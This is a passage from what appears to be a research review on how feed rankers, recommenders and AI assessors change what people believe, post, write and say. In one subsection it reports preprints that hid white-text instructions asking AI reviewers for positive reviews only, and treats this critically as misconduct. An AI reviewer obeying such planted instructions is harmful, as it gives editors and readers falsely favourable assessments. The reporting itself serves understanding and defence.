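Turning on X's algorithm did change some political opinions. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological one to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, enough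 to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile.

Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The same index changed by 0.02 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction and too little to distinguish from zero. This part of the experiment had three times as many participants, enough to rule out a shift back of 0.12 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues point to a similar result from the 2020 US election, when researchers working with Meta replaced Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones and detected no change in political attitudes. An assessor who only had results from turning the ranker off could wrongly conclude that it had never influenced anyone.

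Neither switch on X affected party loyalty or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other one. The new rankers that Stray and colleagues tested did reduce affective polarization, but the effect was very small, averaging 0.027 standard deviations. This narrowed the gap by about 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap has been widening in the US by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction offset about two and a half years of widening. Gauthier and colleagues' margin of error on their own polarization measure was about as large, so they could have missed a change of this size.

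When the five rankers were tested separately, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" were the two that had statistically significant effects, each reducing polarization by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment that Stray and colleagues describe, Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts down in X feeds for ten days and narrowed the gap by 2.1 degrees. A chronological feed does not filter out hostility from the accounts a person follows, which may be why these targeted changes reduced polarization when switching off the algorithm did not.

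On TipTop, a month of random posts had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and Kalra's survey was large enough to rule out changes as small as 5 percentage points. The shifts on X were about that size, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### What people post and share

TipTop users with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Most of that drop came from the people who had seen the most toxic posts before. They shared 34% fewer and also used the platform less. But when users with random feeds saw a toxic post, they were 18% more likely to share it than users with the normal ranker.

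The share of toxic posts that a person passes on can rise without any change in their taste for such posts. Someone who wants to share two toxic posts a month will share about 5% of them if they see 38, and about 11% if they see 19. Kalra concludes that people seek out posts that suit their tastes even when the ranker stops supplying them. The behavior of the lightest viewers is consistent with this, since they saw three more toxic posts a month than before but did not share more.

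Kalra estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1% reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. In the raw results, sharing fell about three-quarters as much as exposure (20% against 27%), but partly because people left the app or used it less. The 0.16% estimate is meant to isolate the effect of exposure, but it depends on a model in which users' tastes are fixed, so it is weak evidence that they are.

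A US experiment found a clearer effect on what people write. Users who saw less toxic content wrote less toxic posts and comments themselves. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues report the six-week experiment, which covered Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. According to ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), written by one of the researchers, 742 users installed a browser extension that scored posts and comments for toxicity and hid toxic ones at random.

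This is the best evidence here that changing a feed changes what users write, although the extension filtered posts instead of ranking them. The result has at least two explanations. Users may have imitated a calmer feed, or they may have had fewer insults to answer. In the second case, they would be as rude as before the next time someone provoked them. Having fewer insults to answer could also explain why the effect was clearer than on TipTop, where Kalra measured whether people shared others' posts, not how they wrote their own.

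The two other experiments add little on this point. Gauthier and colleagues measured which accounts people followed and how much they said they used X, not what they posted. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments by their participants, but their main results concern attitudes, experiences and time spent.

### Showing a quality score next to the likes

A platform could also change the feedback it displays without changing its ranker. In *Beyond Likes*, Wu and Zhao (2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment, recording their plan before they collected the data. They asked 496 people in the US which of four Reddit comments they would most like to post in discussions of subjects such as immigration and military spending.

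Each comment had a popularity score based on Reddit votes and a quality score from a language model, which rated it from 0 to 10 on principles from positive psychology, such as kindness and constructive engagement. Two of the four comments were popular but had low quality scores, and the other two were the reverse. The table shows how often people chose one of the higher-quality comments.

| Scores on display | Chose a higher-quality comment |
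|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Popularity only | 50.9% |
| Quality only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

When comments had no scores, people preferred the higher-quality ones by about 2 to 1. Showing only popularity scores eliminated that preference, while showing only quality scores raised it to about 5 to 1. Adding quality scores to popularity scores increased the share of people choosing a higher-quality comment by 17.6 percentage points, but this only returned it to its level without any scores. (Wu and Zhao report the increase as 32.6 points, which is the gap between the quality-only and popularity-only conditions.) Judging by these figures, a platform could get the same benefit by hiding popularity scores.

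The scores appeared before people chose, so they worked as advice. Reinforcement would require a reward after the choice, and nobody received one. Participants also selected comments instead of writing them. The screen called the language model's rating an "expert score", and people might give it less weight if they knew it came from a language model or came to think the model favored one political side.

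### Whether changing the ranker back undoes its effects

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lasting effect of X's algorithm to the accounts people followed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The chronological feed draws on the same accounts, so these choices affect it too. The researchers estimate that the share of posts from conservative accounts would be 60% higher in the switchers' chronological feeds than in the feeds of those who stayed. Among participants who started on the algorithmic feed, turning it off made almost no difference to whom they followed.

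Timothy Graham, a communication researcher in Australia, describes this as new following patterns that lasted after users switched back. The experiment supports his description only indirectly, because no participant had the algorithm turned on and then off again. It measured the effect of turning the algorithm on in people who had chosen the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off in people who had not. The two groups differed in age, education and use of X. Gauthier and colleagues found that these differences did not explain the results, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured difference, such as a desire for control, might.

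If their explanation is right, removing a ranker leaves part of its influence in place, because users keep the lists of accounts they built up while it was running. Asking users to review those lists might help, though none of these experiments tested that. It is also unknown whether people would return to their old way of posting. To find out, researchers would have to turn a ranker on and off for the same people and track what they write throughout.

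These experiments also leave most of the platform unchanged. Kalra's random feeds went to 1% of TipTop's users, so creators had no reason to make different posts. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because users would then see posts by people whose feeds had also changed.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, reproduced part of this loop on a small scale by letting each participant's clicks reorder the news that later participants saw. Left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers each had their own list. A click added this many points to an article's popularity on a given list:

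points = (1 + η × h) × (1 − λ × d)

Here h is 1 if the reader also highlighted the article (the equivalent of a like) and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if the list belongs to a different political group from the reader's. The platform chooses η, the reward for highlighting, and λ, the degree of personalization. With η at 100, one reader who clicks and highlights counts as much as 101 who only click. With λ at 1, readers outside a group have no effect on its list.

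People with more extreme views highlighted articles more often, so a high η gave them more influence over the lists. When D'Ignazi and colleagues combined a strong reward for highlighting with strong personalization, articles that these readers favored rose to the top, and moderate readers then clicked on them more often. The moderate readers' clicks changed because the order changed, and the researchers did not test whether these readers' opinions changed too. But the algorithm uses those clicks in the next ranking whether or not they reflect a new opinion.

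A platform also has to consider whether a different ranker would reduce use or worsen users' experiences. Time spent on TipTop fell by 35% when users saw random posts, and the users most affected moved to other apps. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also found that people spent less time on the platforms where toxic posts were hidden and more on others. The effects on time spent were much smaller with the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested. On average, people spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly with the rankers called "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes". Another ranker, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", reduced polarization without a statistically significant decline in users' experiences.

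## Checking how creators and institutions adjust to AI evaluators

People who deliberately adjust to an algorithm act on their beliefs about it, which may be false. A musician may stop putting links in posts after reading an article about how X ranks them, and a job applicant may describe herself as logical because she expects software to favor logical applicants.

### Listeners who try to steer their recommendations

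Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether beliefs about an algorithm are enough to change people's behavior (*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*). They recruited 750 people and kept 657 in the analysis. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song. Before the second session, the researchers told one randomly chosen group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes. They told another group that it would give more weight to how long people spent on each song, and gave a third group no information.

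In fact, the player picked songs at random. Likes had no effect on what anyone heard, so better songs could not have reinforced liking, and any systematic difference between the groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

People told that likes mattered liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time mattered. People told nothing fell about halfway between. The listening-time group used likes less than the uninformed group, even though its instructions did not mention likes, apparently because its members thought likes would now have little effect on the algorithm. This also suggests that people normally assume music services track their likes.

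The evidence on listening time itself is weaker. The information did not clearly change how long people listened on average. Listening time varied more from song to song among people who thought the algorithm was timing them, as it would if they stayed on songs they wanted more of and left the others quickly. But this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

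Cen and colleagues also told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general public's taste in music. The people who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, made 3 more skips within a song's first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They also clicked more on the player's other controls, which the instructions hadn't mentioned, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the whole result.

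The researchers define a strategic user as someone who chooses a reaction partly for its effect on later recommendations. Suppose someone would get 3 points of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that clicking on it will replace ten later videos with cat videos worth 1 point less each. Clicking would gain 3 points and lose 10, so this person scrolls past the video.

Many participants described doing this on their own accounts. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others browsed privately, kept several accounts, or ignored songs they liked so that similar ones would not fill their feeds. The researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and it labeled about 47% as clearly strategic and 28% as clearly not. These percentages are rough because the classifications varied a good deal over ten runs.

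A platform can misread likes that people give for strategic reasons. If a new ranker draws more likes than the old one, its developers may conclude that users prefer it, even though some of those users are liking things to change what it recommends. How often this happens on real platforms is unknown. Cen and colleagues told people what the algorithm took into account, whereas most users of Spotify or TikTok have to work it out for themselves.

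### What a ranker makes worth producing

Creators usually have more at stake than listeners, because a ranker decides how many people see their work. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, describe their competition as an exposure game. Creator i's share of the attention of user u is

shareᵢ(u) = exp(u·sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·sⱼ/τ)

Here u is a list of numbers describing the ranker's estimate of the user's tastes, and sᵢ is a list of the same length describing what creator i makes. The product u·sᵢ multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, which gives an estimate of how well the creator's work matches the user's tastes. The denominator sums over all creators j, including i.

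The temperature, τ, controls how evenly the ranker spreads attention. When τ is close to 0, the best match gets almost all of it. When τ is very large, all creators get nearly equal shares whatever they make. (This is the softmax rule from the learning model, with 1/τ in place of β.) Each creator picks the content that maximizes their average share across all users. The squares of the numbers in sᵢ must add up to 1, so that no creator can gain attention by making every number larger.

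Suppose 60% of users want only cooking videos, so u = (1, 0), and 40% want only travel videos, so u = (0, 1). Two creators make videos that mix the subjects, with s = (0.71, 0.71), and each gets half the attention. One considers switching to cooking alone, with s = (1, 0). Her match would rise from 0.71 to 1 with cooking fans and fall from 0.71 to 0 with travel fans. The table shows the attention she would get.

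| Temperature | Share of cooking fans' attention | Share of travel fans' attention | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | 57% | 33% | 48% |
| τ = 0.1 | 95% | 0.1% | 57% |

The first figure is exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0.71)), or 2.72 / (2.72 + 2.03). The overall share in that row is 0.6 × 57% + 0.4 × 33%, or about 48%.

At τ = 1 she would lose attention by switching to cooking, so both creators keep making mixed videos. At τ = 0.1 she gains attention by switching, which leaves her rival with 43%. The rival can get back to 50% only by switching too, and then nobody makes videos for the travel fans. Three creators would not all stay with cooking, because each would get a third of the attention and any one of them could get 40% or slightly more by moving to travel or mixed videos.

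Hron and colleagues prove a more general version of this. When τ is high enough, creators gain almost nothing by departing from content aimed at the average user. When τ is low, they have reason to find and defend a niche, and sometimes no stable outcome exists, so creators could keep changing what they make indefinitely.

In the model, exploration, which means showing some posts partly at random to learn whether people like them, raises τ. This makes it harder for niche creators to reach the people who want their work, so they have less reason to produce it. The result contradicts the common intuition that exploration should help unusual work find an audience.

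The researchers also ran the game with simulated creators and real users' tastes, taken from a film-rating site and a music service. At τ = 1, the creators converged on nearly identical content. When the ranker represented each user of the film site with 50 numbers instead of 3, creators had more reason to make films that suited men, who were 71% of that site's users.

Hron and colleagues propose running such simulations before a platform launches a ranker. A platform learns little about creators from an ordinary test, in which some viewers get the new ranker. Creators need time to adapt, and the platform cannot easily put two groups of them under different rankers when both groups serve the same viewers.

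The model assumes that creators know how the ranker represents users, can place their own work exactly where they want it, and care only about exposure. It also assumes that total attention is fixed. Real creators have to guess how the ranker represents users, and many care about more than exposure. The model can therefore suggest which way a ranker pushes creators, but measuring how far they move requires field data.

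### How creators respond in practice

*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users. For two weeks in September 2021, Twitter's ranker multiplied by 16 the scores of tweets from a randomly chosen third of these users. Boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others. In the two weeks after the boost ended, the boosted users spent about 1% more time on Twitter and wrote about 1.7% more tweets.

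Users could not see that Twitter had boosted them or how many people saw their tweets, only the extra likes and replies. The experiment therefore measures reinforcement with almost no deliberate adjustment mixed in, which is rare in data from a real platform.

The average response may be small because most people had little to respond to. The median user received 8 likes, retweets and replies in both groups, so the boost mainly added to the engagement of people who already had plenty. Mummalaneni and colleagues also estimated that a single extra like, retweet or reply kept users on Twitter for about 8 more seconds on average, but kept the most responsive 1% for more than 2 extra minutes. This 1% tended to have older accounts and to use Twitter on fewer days. The estimates depend heavily on the method. A simpler model gave an average of less than 1 second, but the researchers prefer the larger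 figure because the simpler model assumes that everyone responds equally.

Rankers can also affect how much people produce by changing what they watch. For *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues worked with a large video platform that withheld 15% of its most popular creators from a random group of viewers for eight days in January 2021. As a result, the creators these viewers saw were about a quarter less popular. In a sample of 100,000 people who both watched and uploaded videos, those with the altered feed watched 1.34% less and uploaded 2.71% more.

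Their videos drew no more likes, comments or shares than the control group's, so a bigger reward does not explain the extra uploads. Zeng and colleagues suggest that people who watch less have more time to make videos, and that people who see fewer stars may think better of their own chances. Only the second explanation involves a belief about how the ranker will treat them, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

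Creators may also produce less when a ranker becomes more accurate. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) presents a model in which more accurate recommendations please viewers at first but reduce creators' motivation to produce. The paper also describes an experiment on a video platform in which creators who got more exposure made more videos, with no loss of quality.

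These results all concern how much people produce, and there is less evidence on whether creators change their subjects. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) reports a three-week trial on a short-video platform, where topics that the ranker delivered more often also drew more new videos. The correlation across hundreds of topics was 0.2, so one quantity accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. The paper presents this as a sign that the platform can influence creators. But a topic with more new videos also gives the ranker more to deliver, so the influence could run the other way.

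If exposure does motivate creators, a platform can use it as a reward. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that earns money from advertising and rewards creators by showing their work to more people, including some who aren't interested in it. When the platform can also pay creators in cash, it makes fewer of these unwanted recommendations. This suggests that developers who want a certain kind of post could pay creators to make it rather than push it on everyone, although the paper is theoretical and did not test this on a real platform.

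### Reading X's code

In January 2026, X published the code for its new ranker, which lets creators see in detail how the system judges their posts. According to X (2026), the ranker's neural network shares its design with xAI's language model Grok and predicts 15 reactions to each post. Four of these lower the post's score: pressing "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting. A separate step lowers the scores of further posts by the same author so that one person does not fill the feed.

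According to the same documentation, X removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, along with most of its rules of thumb. The ranker estimates which posts are relevant using patterns it learned from users' past behavior. Creators can see in the code which reactions count, but they can't work out from it which posts will provoke those reactions.

The Knight First Amendment Institute published an analysis of Twitter's earlier code that reached a similar conclusion. A higher score leads to more views through a feedback loop between users and the algorithm, and only Twitter's own experiments could show how many more.

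Creators and marketers have still drawn many lessons from the code. Houghton's *X Opens Algorithm* (2026) advised musicians about native video, reply loops and link penalties. X's documentation from May mentions no penalty for links, though the model could learn to rank posts with links lower if people engage with them less. In August, Malk's *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm* told readers that a shared link to a post was worth 40 likes. By December, another creator's thread, Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, gave a shared link 20 points and a like 0.708, making the link worth about 28 likes.

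Such advice is much better evidence of what creators believe than of how the ranker works, and it can go out of date quickly because X keeps changing the system. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that X gave priority in July to posts from people who follow each other. Mick counts four increases since August in the penalty for a predicted "not interested" response. He also says that X has begun to label posts that fish for replies, and that predicted replies to these posts may no longer count. He says he cannot confirm this because one switch is missing from the public code.

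If Mick is right about the labels, X is responding to creators who adjusted to an earlier version. Asking for replies makes sense under a formula that rewards them, but once many people do it, a reply is a weaker sign that a post is worth reading.

None of these guides is evidence that creators changed their posts. Because the January release has an exact date, an assessor could check by counting hashtags on the same accounts for a few months before and after it. PiunikaWeb had told readers that hashtags would no longer do much, so a sudden drop in January would point to deliberate adjustment. Asking creators what they had read would also help, since a drop among people who never saw the advice would need another explanation.

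In *Auf GitHub*, Pensler describes a tool that X introduced in August 2026 for people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. It lets them download a file that shows how the ranking system affected their posts and account. Researchers could ask volunteers for these files and compare what the volunteers believe about the ranking system with what it did to their posts.

### Writing for AI search

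Website owners face a similar problem with AI search engines, which answer a question in a few paragraphs and cite some of the pages they draw on. Owners who once competed for a high place in a list of links now compete for a mention in the answer. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues rewrote web pages in nine ways and measured how much of the answer drew on them. Adding quotations, statistics or citations increased a page's visibility by up to about 40%. Stuffing it with keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, did not help.

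When one page gains visibility, much of that gain can come from other pages. In one test, adding citations more than doubled the visibility of pages that ranked fifth in ordinary search, while the visibility of the top-ranked pages fell by about 30%. This is the result to expect from the exposure game when attention is limited. If every site added citations, many would be doing the work only to keep their place.

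The experiment shows that this kind of writing could make a page more visible, but not how many writers have adopted it. It also used language models from 2023, so its advice may no longer hold. Adding a relevant statistic with a real source improves a page for readers, but adding quotations for show only makes it more visible. A developer could reduce such padding by having the search engine check whether each citation supports the sentence it is attached to.

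### Political parties after Facebook's 2018 change

In 2018 Facebook changed its ranker to give more weight to comments and shares, to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions. Hron and colleagues use the change as an example of how a ranker affects what people produce. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, warned that the change was boosting junk and divisive content, and Hron and colleagues write that it increased negative political messaging in Poland.

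A 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, drew on Facebook's internal documents to report how political parties responded to its new algorithm. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and attributed the change to the algorithm. Parties elsewhere in Europe made similar complaints to Facebook's researchers.

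A rise of 30 percentage points is far larger than anything in the studies of ordinary users. A much faster response is plausible for a party, because it has staff who watch its reach and can decide in a single meeting to post differently.

But the figure is the team's own estimate, and a party that has turned negative has an obvious motive to blame Facebook. Polish politics could also have become more hostile in those years for other reasons. Counting the same parties' negative posts before and after the change would provide better evidence, especially if compared with their posts on sites whose rankers had stayed the same. If the parties turned negative only on Facebook, the evidence that the ranker was responsible would be much stronger.

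The parties' complaints matter even if the estimate is too high. The parties told Facebook they disliked the kind of campaigning they thought its ranker rewarded. A developer who looked only at their posts would have concluded that they wanted to attack their opponents more often.

### Applicants who face an AI assessor

Someone who steers a music recommender wants it to learn their taste accurately, or at least to recommend good songs. A person applying for a loan or a job wants a favorable decision, even if it is inaccurate. Cen and colleagues use this difference to distinguish their work from earlier research on how people adapt to automated decisions. The difference gives institutions more reason for concern than music services have.

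Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) found in *AI assessment changes human behavior* that people who thought AI, rather than a human, was evaluating them emphasized their analytical traits and played down qualities such as empathy, creativity and intuition. The research included 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants, according to the University of St.Gallen. The studies simulated assessments in the laboratory and in the field, and the researchers also worked with Equalture, a company that sells game-based hiring tests, as they explain in *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior*.

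The researchers expected this because many people think computers process facts and numbers rationally and have no emotional intelligence. PsyPost (2026) compares it to an interview with a person, in which applicants also guess what the assessor wants and act accordingly. Applicants may guess wrong about AI. For example, a hospital could use an AI tool to find nurses with empathy, and applicants who assumed that logic would score higher would hide the quality the hospital wanted.

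The effect on hiring depends on which applicants adjust. If all applicants exaggerate their analytical side equally, their ranking may stay much the same, though the employer learns less about their other qualities. If only some do, the tool partly measures what people believe about AI. Two equally warm applicants could get different scores because one had read that a computer would mark the test.

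Organizations face calls for transparency and new laws that require them to disclose their use of AI in assessments. Disclosure is fair to applicants, but it also creates the conditions for this effect, because applicants learn that an AI will assess them but not which qualities will count in their favor. Goergen and colleagues therefore advise employers to explain what the AI evaluates and to check regularly whether applicants are becoming more alike.

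Explaining the criteria should correct false guesses, but it may also lead more people to adjust their behavior to the criteria. Cen and colleagues found that participants used likes more when they heard that likes counted. An employer that says it is looking for empathy will probably get more applications that claim it. Explaining the criteria works best for qualities that are hard to fake, such as performance on a task taken from the job.

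To measure the effect in its own hiring, an employer could have both a person and an AI tool assess every application, but tell each applicant about only one of them, chosen at random, before they answer. It would have to tell applicants about both before making a decision. A difference between the two groups' answers would show the effect of mentioning AI. Comparing this year's applicants with those from before the employer adopted the tool would be less reliable, because different people may be applying.

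### Papers written for AI reviewers, and new rules for authors

Some researchers have tried to influence AI assessors more directly. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported in *'Positive review only'* that 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) by authors from 14 institutions contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. The researchers used white text or tiny type, which a human reader would miss but a language model would read. Some of the instructions asked for positive reviews only.

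One co-author defended hiding prompts that ask AI for a favorable review, saying they catch lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. A hidden instruction to include a harmless, unusual phrase in the review would catch them just as well, without asking for praise. The organizers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, declared in 2025 that hiding a prompt to get a favorable AI review is scientific misconduct.

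Nikkei found only seventeen papers and may have missed others. Its report also doesn't establish whether any of the instructions worked. The case is still unusually clear evidence of deliberate adjustment, because the hidden text has no purpose except to influence a language model. Most other changes in how researchers write for AI readers would be harder to distinguish from ordinary changes in style.

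Institutions have also changed their rules because authors now use AI. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects.

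Submissions still rose, to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* in Times Higher Education. The total might have risen further without the limit, so the increase doesn't show that the limit failed. The total can also grow under a per-person limit if more people submit. Some of these people may be new to arXiv, which would be a composition effect, while others may be co-authors of prolific researchers who have reached their two-paper limit, which would be an adjustment to the new rule. arXiv could tell these apart by checking who submits the papers of researchers who used to post three or more a month.

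Employers and funders who receive more applications than they can tell apart may give written material less weight. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a Canadian government foresight body, expects some to turn to tests, in-person interviews, strong references and personal networks. These are harder to produce with a chatbot. But Policy Horizons also warns that they could worsen nepotism and disadvantage neurodivergent applicants and people without strong professional networks, including those who never used AI to write an application.

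## Checking whether chatbots changed the words people use

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the word "delve", which the chatbot used heavily at the time, became far more common in scientific abstracts. Scientists may have picked up the word from ChatGPT, or they may have pasted in sentences it wrote, in which case their own vocabulary may not have changed.

Written text rarely shows which of these happened. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews several estimates of how much scientific writing has passed through a language model. One analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts puts the share at 13.5% or more in 2024. Another, of 1.1 million papers up to September 2024, puts AI-modified content at as much as 22% in computer science and 9% in mathematics.

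The first of these estimates is based on excess vocabulary, or how much more often words like "delve" appear than expected. Researchers take the excess as a sign that a chatbot processed the text. If some scientists now write "delve" unaided, the method counts their abstracts as AI-processed. A researcher who assumed that scientists wrote the abstracts unaided could read the same excess as a change in how scientists write.

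Unscripted speech avoids most of this problem because people have to choose each word themselves. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore looked in podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The July 2026 revision covers episodes up to April of that year.

### Choosing the words and the podcasts

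To find out which words ChatGPT overuses, the researchers took scientific abstracts and asked three GPT models to polish, improve or clarify them. Editing leaves the subject of a text alone, so a word that becomes more common probably reflects the model's style. They then compared the share of abstracts containing each word, p, before and after editing:

GPT score = ln(p / (1 − p)) after editing − ln(p / (1 − p)) before editing

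Suppose a word appears in 1% of the originals and 10% of the edited versions. Its odds, p / (1 − p), rise from 0.010 to 0.111, a factor of 11, and its score is the natural log of that factor, 2.4. "Delve" scored above 4, so editing raised its odds by a factor of more than 50. "Underscore", "boast" and "meticulous" scored above 2.5. Nobody knows which models and prompts people used most, so each word's final score is the median over 1,000 random weightings of them.

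Yakura and colleagues started with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes from a public catalog and used software to keep those with at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute stretch. Because two hosts can still read from a script, three people also rated 399 episodes for spontaneity, judging by filler words, hesitations and corrections. The researchers used these ratings to train a classifier that was about 90% accurate, then used it to select 824,634 episodes with 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted talk.

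The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" suddenly becomes more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription system, and this could look like a change in speech. They also used a language model to discard irrelevant meanings, so that a mention of Taylor Swift would not count as a use of "swift".

### A synthetic control for "delve"

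The use of "delve" might have risen or fallen after 2022 even without ChatGPT. To estimate that change, Yakura and colleagues compared "delve" with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT should not have affected. Economists typically use this method to compare a state that passed a law with a mix of states that didn't.

The researchers first excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve". If people say "delve" more, they may say "explore" less, so a control that included "explore" would exaggerate the gap. They also excluded words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses. From the rest they took the 100 words whose use had followed the most similar path to that of "delve" over the six years before the release, and calculated the mix that matched its path best:

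expected "delve" = 0.24 × "arc" + 0.20 × "dose" + 0.16 × "convey" + 0.12 × "trauma" + 0.11 × "Mars" + …

Each word in the formula stands for the logarithm of the share of episodes that contain it in a given month. The weights add up to 1, and a few other words supply the remaining 18%. The words look arbitrary because the method matches how often people used them and ignores what they mean. If the mix followed "delve" closely for six years and then diverged from it when ChatGPT appeared, ChatGPT is a plausible cause.

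A mix chosen to fit past data usually fits later data less well, even if nothing has happened. Yakura and colleagues checked for this with a placebo test, which repeats the analysis on words that should show no effect. They built a synthetic control for each of the 100 donor words and compared the control's average squared error before and after the release. The error for "delve" grew about fourfold, more than for any donor word. If the release had made no difference, "delve" would have had a 1 in 101 chance of coming first.

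The researchers also tested other supposed release dates for ChatGPT. With 28 earlier dates, the use of words typical of ChatGPT showed almost no change in trend. The change appeared only when the period after the supposed date included the real release.

The method still assumes that ChatGPT didn't change how often people use the donor words. That may not be true, since a chatbot could affect all of English a little. The gap would understate the effect on "delve" if ChatGPT also made "arc" and "dose" more common, and overstate it if ChatGPT made them less common.

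### What happened in the podcasts

In science and technology podcasts, about 44% more episodes contained "delve" 13 to 18 months after the release than expected from its synthetic control. The table gives the estimates for each group of podcasts, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
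| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| Sample of all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

The increase is clear in science and technology, borderline in business and education, and undetectable in the general sample. It makes sense that people who talk about science would change first, because AI-assisted text spread early in their field. But the intervals are wide and overlap, so the ranking of the other categories could be due to chance.

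By late 2025, the estimate for "delve" in science and technology was 15% below the control. The interval includes zero, so the word may have fallen below its old level or only returned to it. The fall below the control is statistically significant only in the general sample.

Other words rose along with "delve". Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 3,535 words and looked at the 36 with the highest GPT scores. Relative to their controls, 28 of these became more common (13 clearly) and 8 became less common (2 clearly). On average, growth in the use of the 36 words sped up by about 7% a year, or roughly 11% over 18 months. The paper also reports a median peak of about 50% above the control, but this measures each word at its highest point, so it exaggerates the typical rise. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer.

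The researchers found a similar rise in "delve" in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, although many speakers may have been reading from notes. Xie and Alanwar cite a separate analysis of 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech, which also found that people were using more of the words chatbots favor.

None of this shows that individual people changed the words they use. The podcast analysis compares the share of episodes containing a word from month to month, but the speakers also vary. If excitement about AI drew academics and consultants who already said "delve" and "meticulous" into podcasting, the share would rise even if nobody's speech changed. Removing the ten science and technology shows that used "delve" most made almost no difference, so a few enthusiasts did not cause the rise, but a broader change in who was speaking could have. An assessor could check this by repeating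 the analysis on only those hosts, among the 38,294 shows in the data, who were recording both before and after November 2022.

It is also unclear where speakers got the words. Someone can pick up "delve" from a chatbot, from an article that a chatbot helped write, or from a colleague who uses one. All three would be effects of chatbots, but only the first requires the speaker to use one.

### Picking up words in a short game

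In an experiment with 496 people, Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change the words someone uses. Participants played 12 rounds of a game in which they typed questions about an image, a chatbot answered, and they had to pick the image out of six. After each round, they described the image aloud. The researchers had randomly assigned the chatbot one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "cup"/"mug" and "fix"/"repair", and told it never to repeat the other word if the player used it.

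During the game, participants used a word 61% of the time if their chatbot had used it, and 17% if it had used the synonym. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles before describing new images with no chatbot present. In those descriptions the figures were 58% and 23%, so most of the effect remained. When the researchers then showed participants both words and asked which they preferred, they chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about how the chatbot chose its words.

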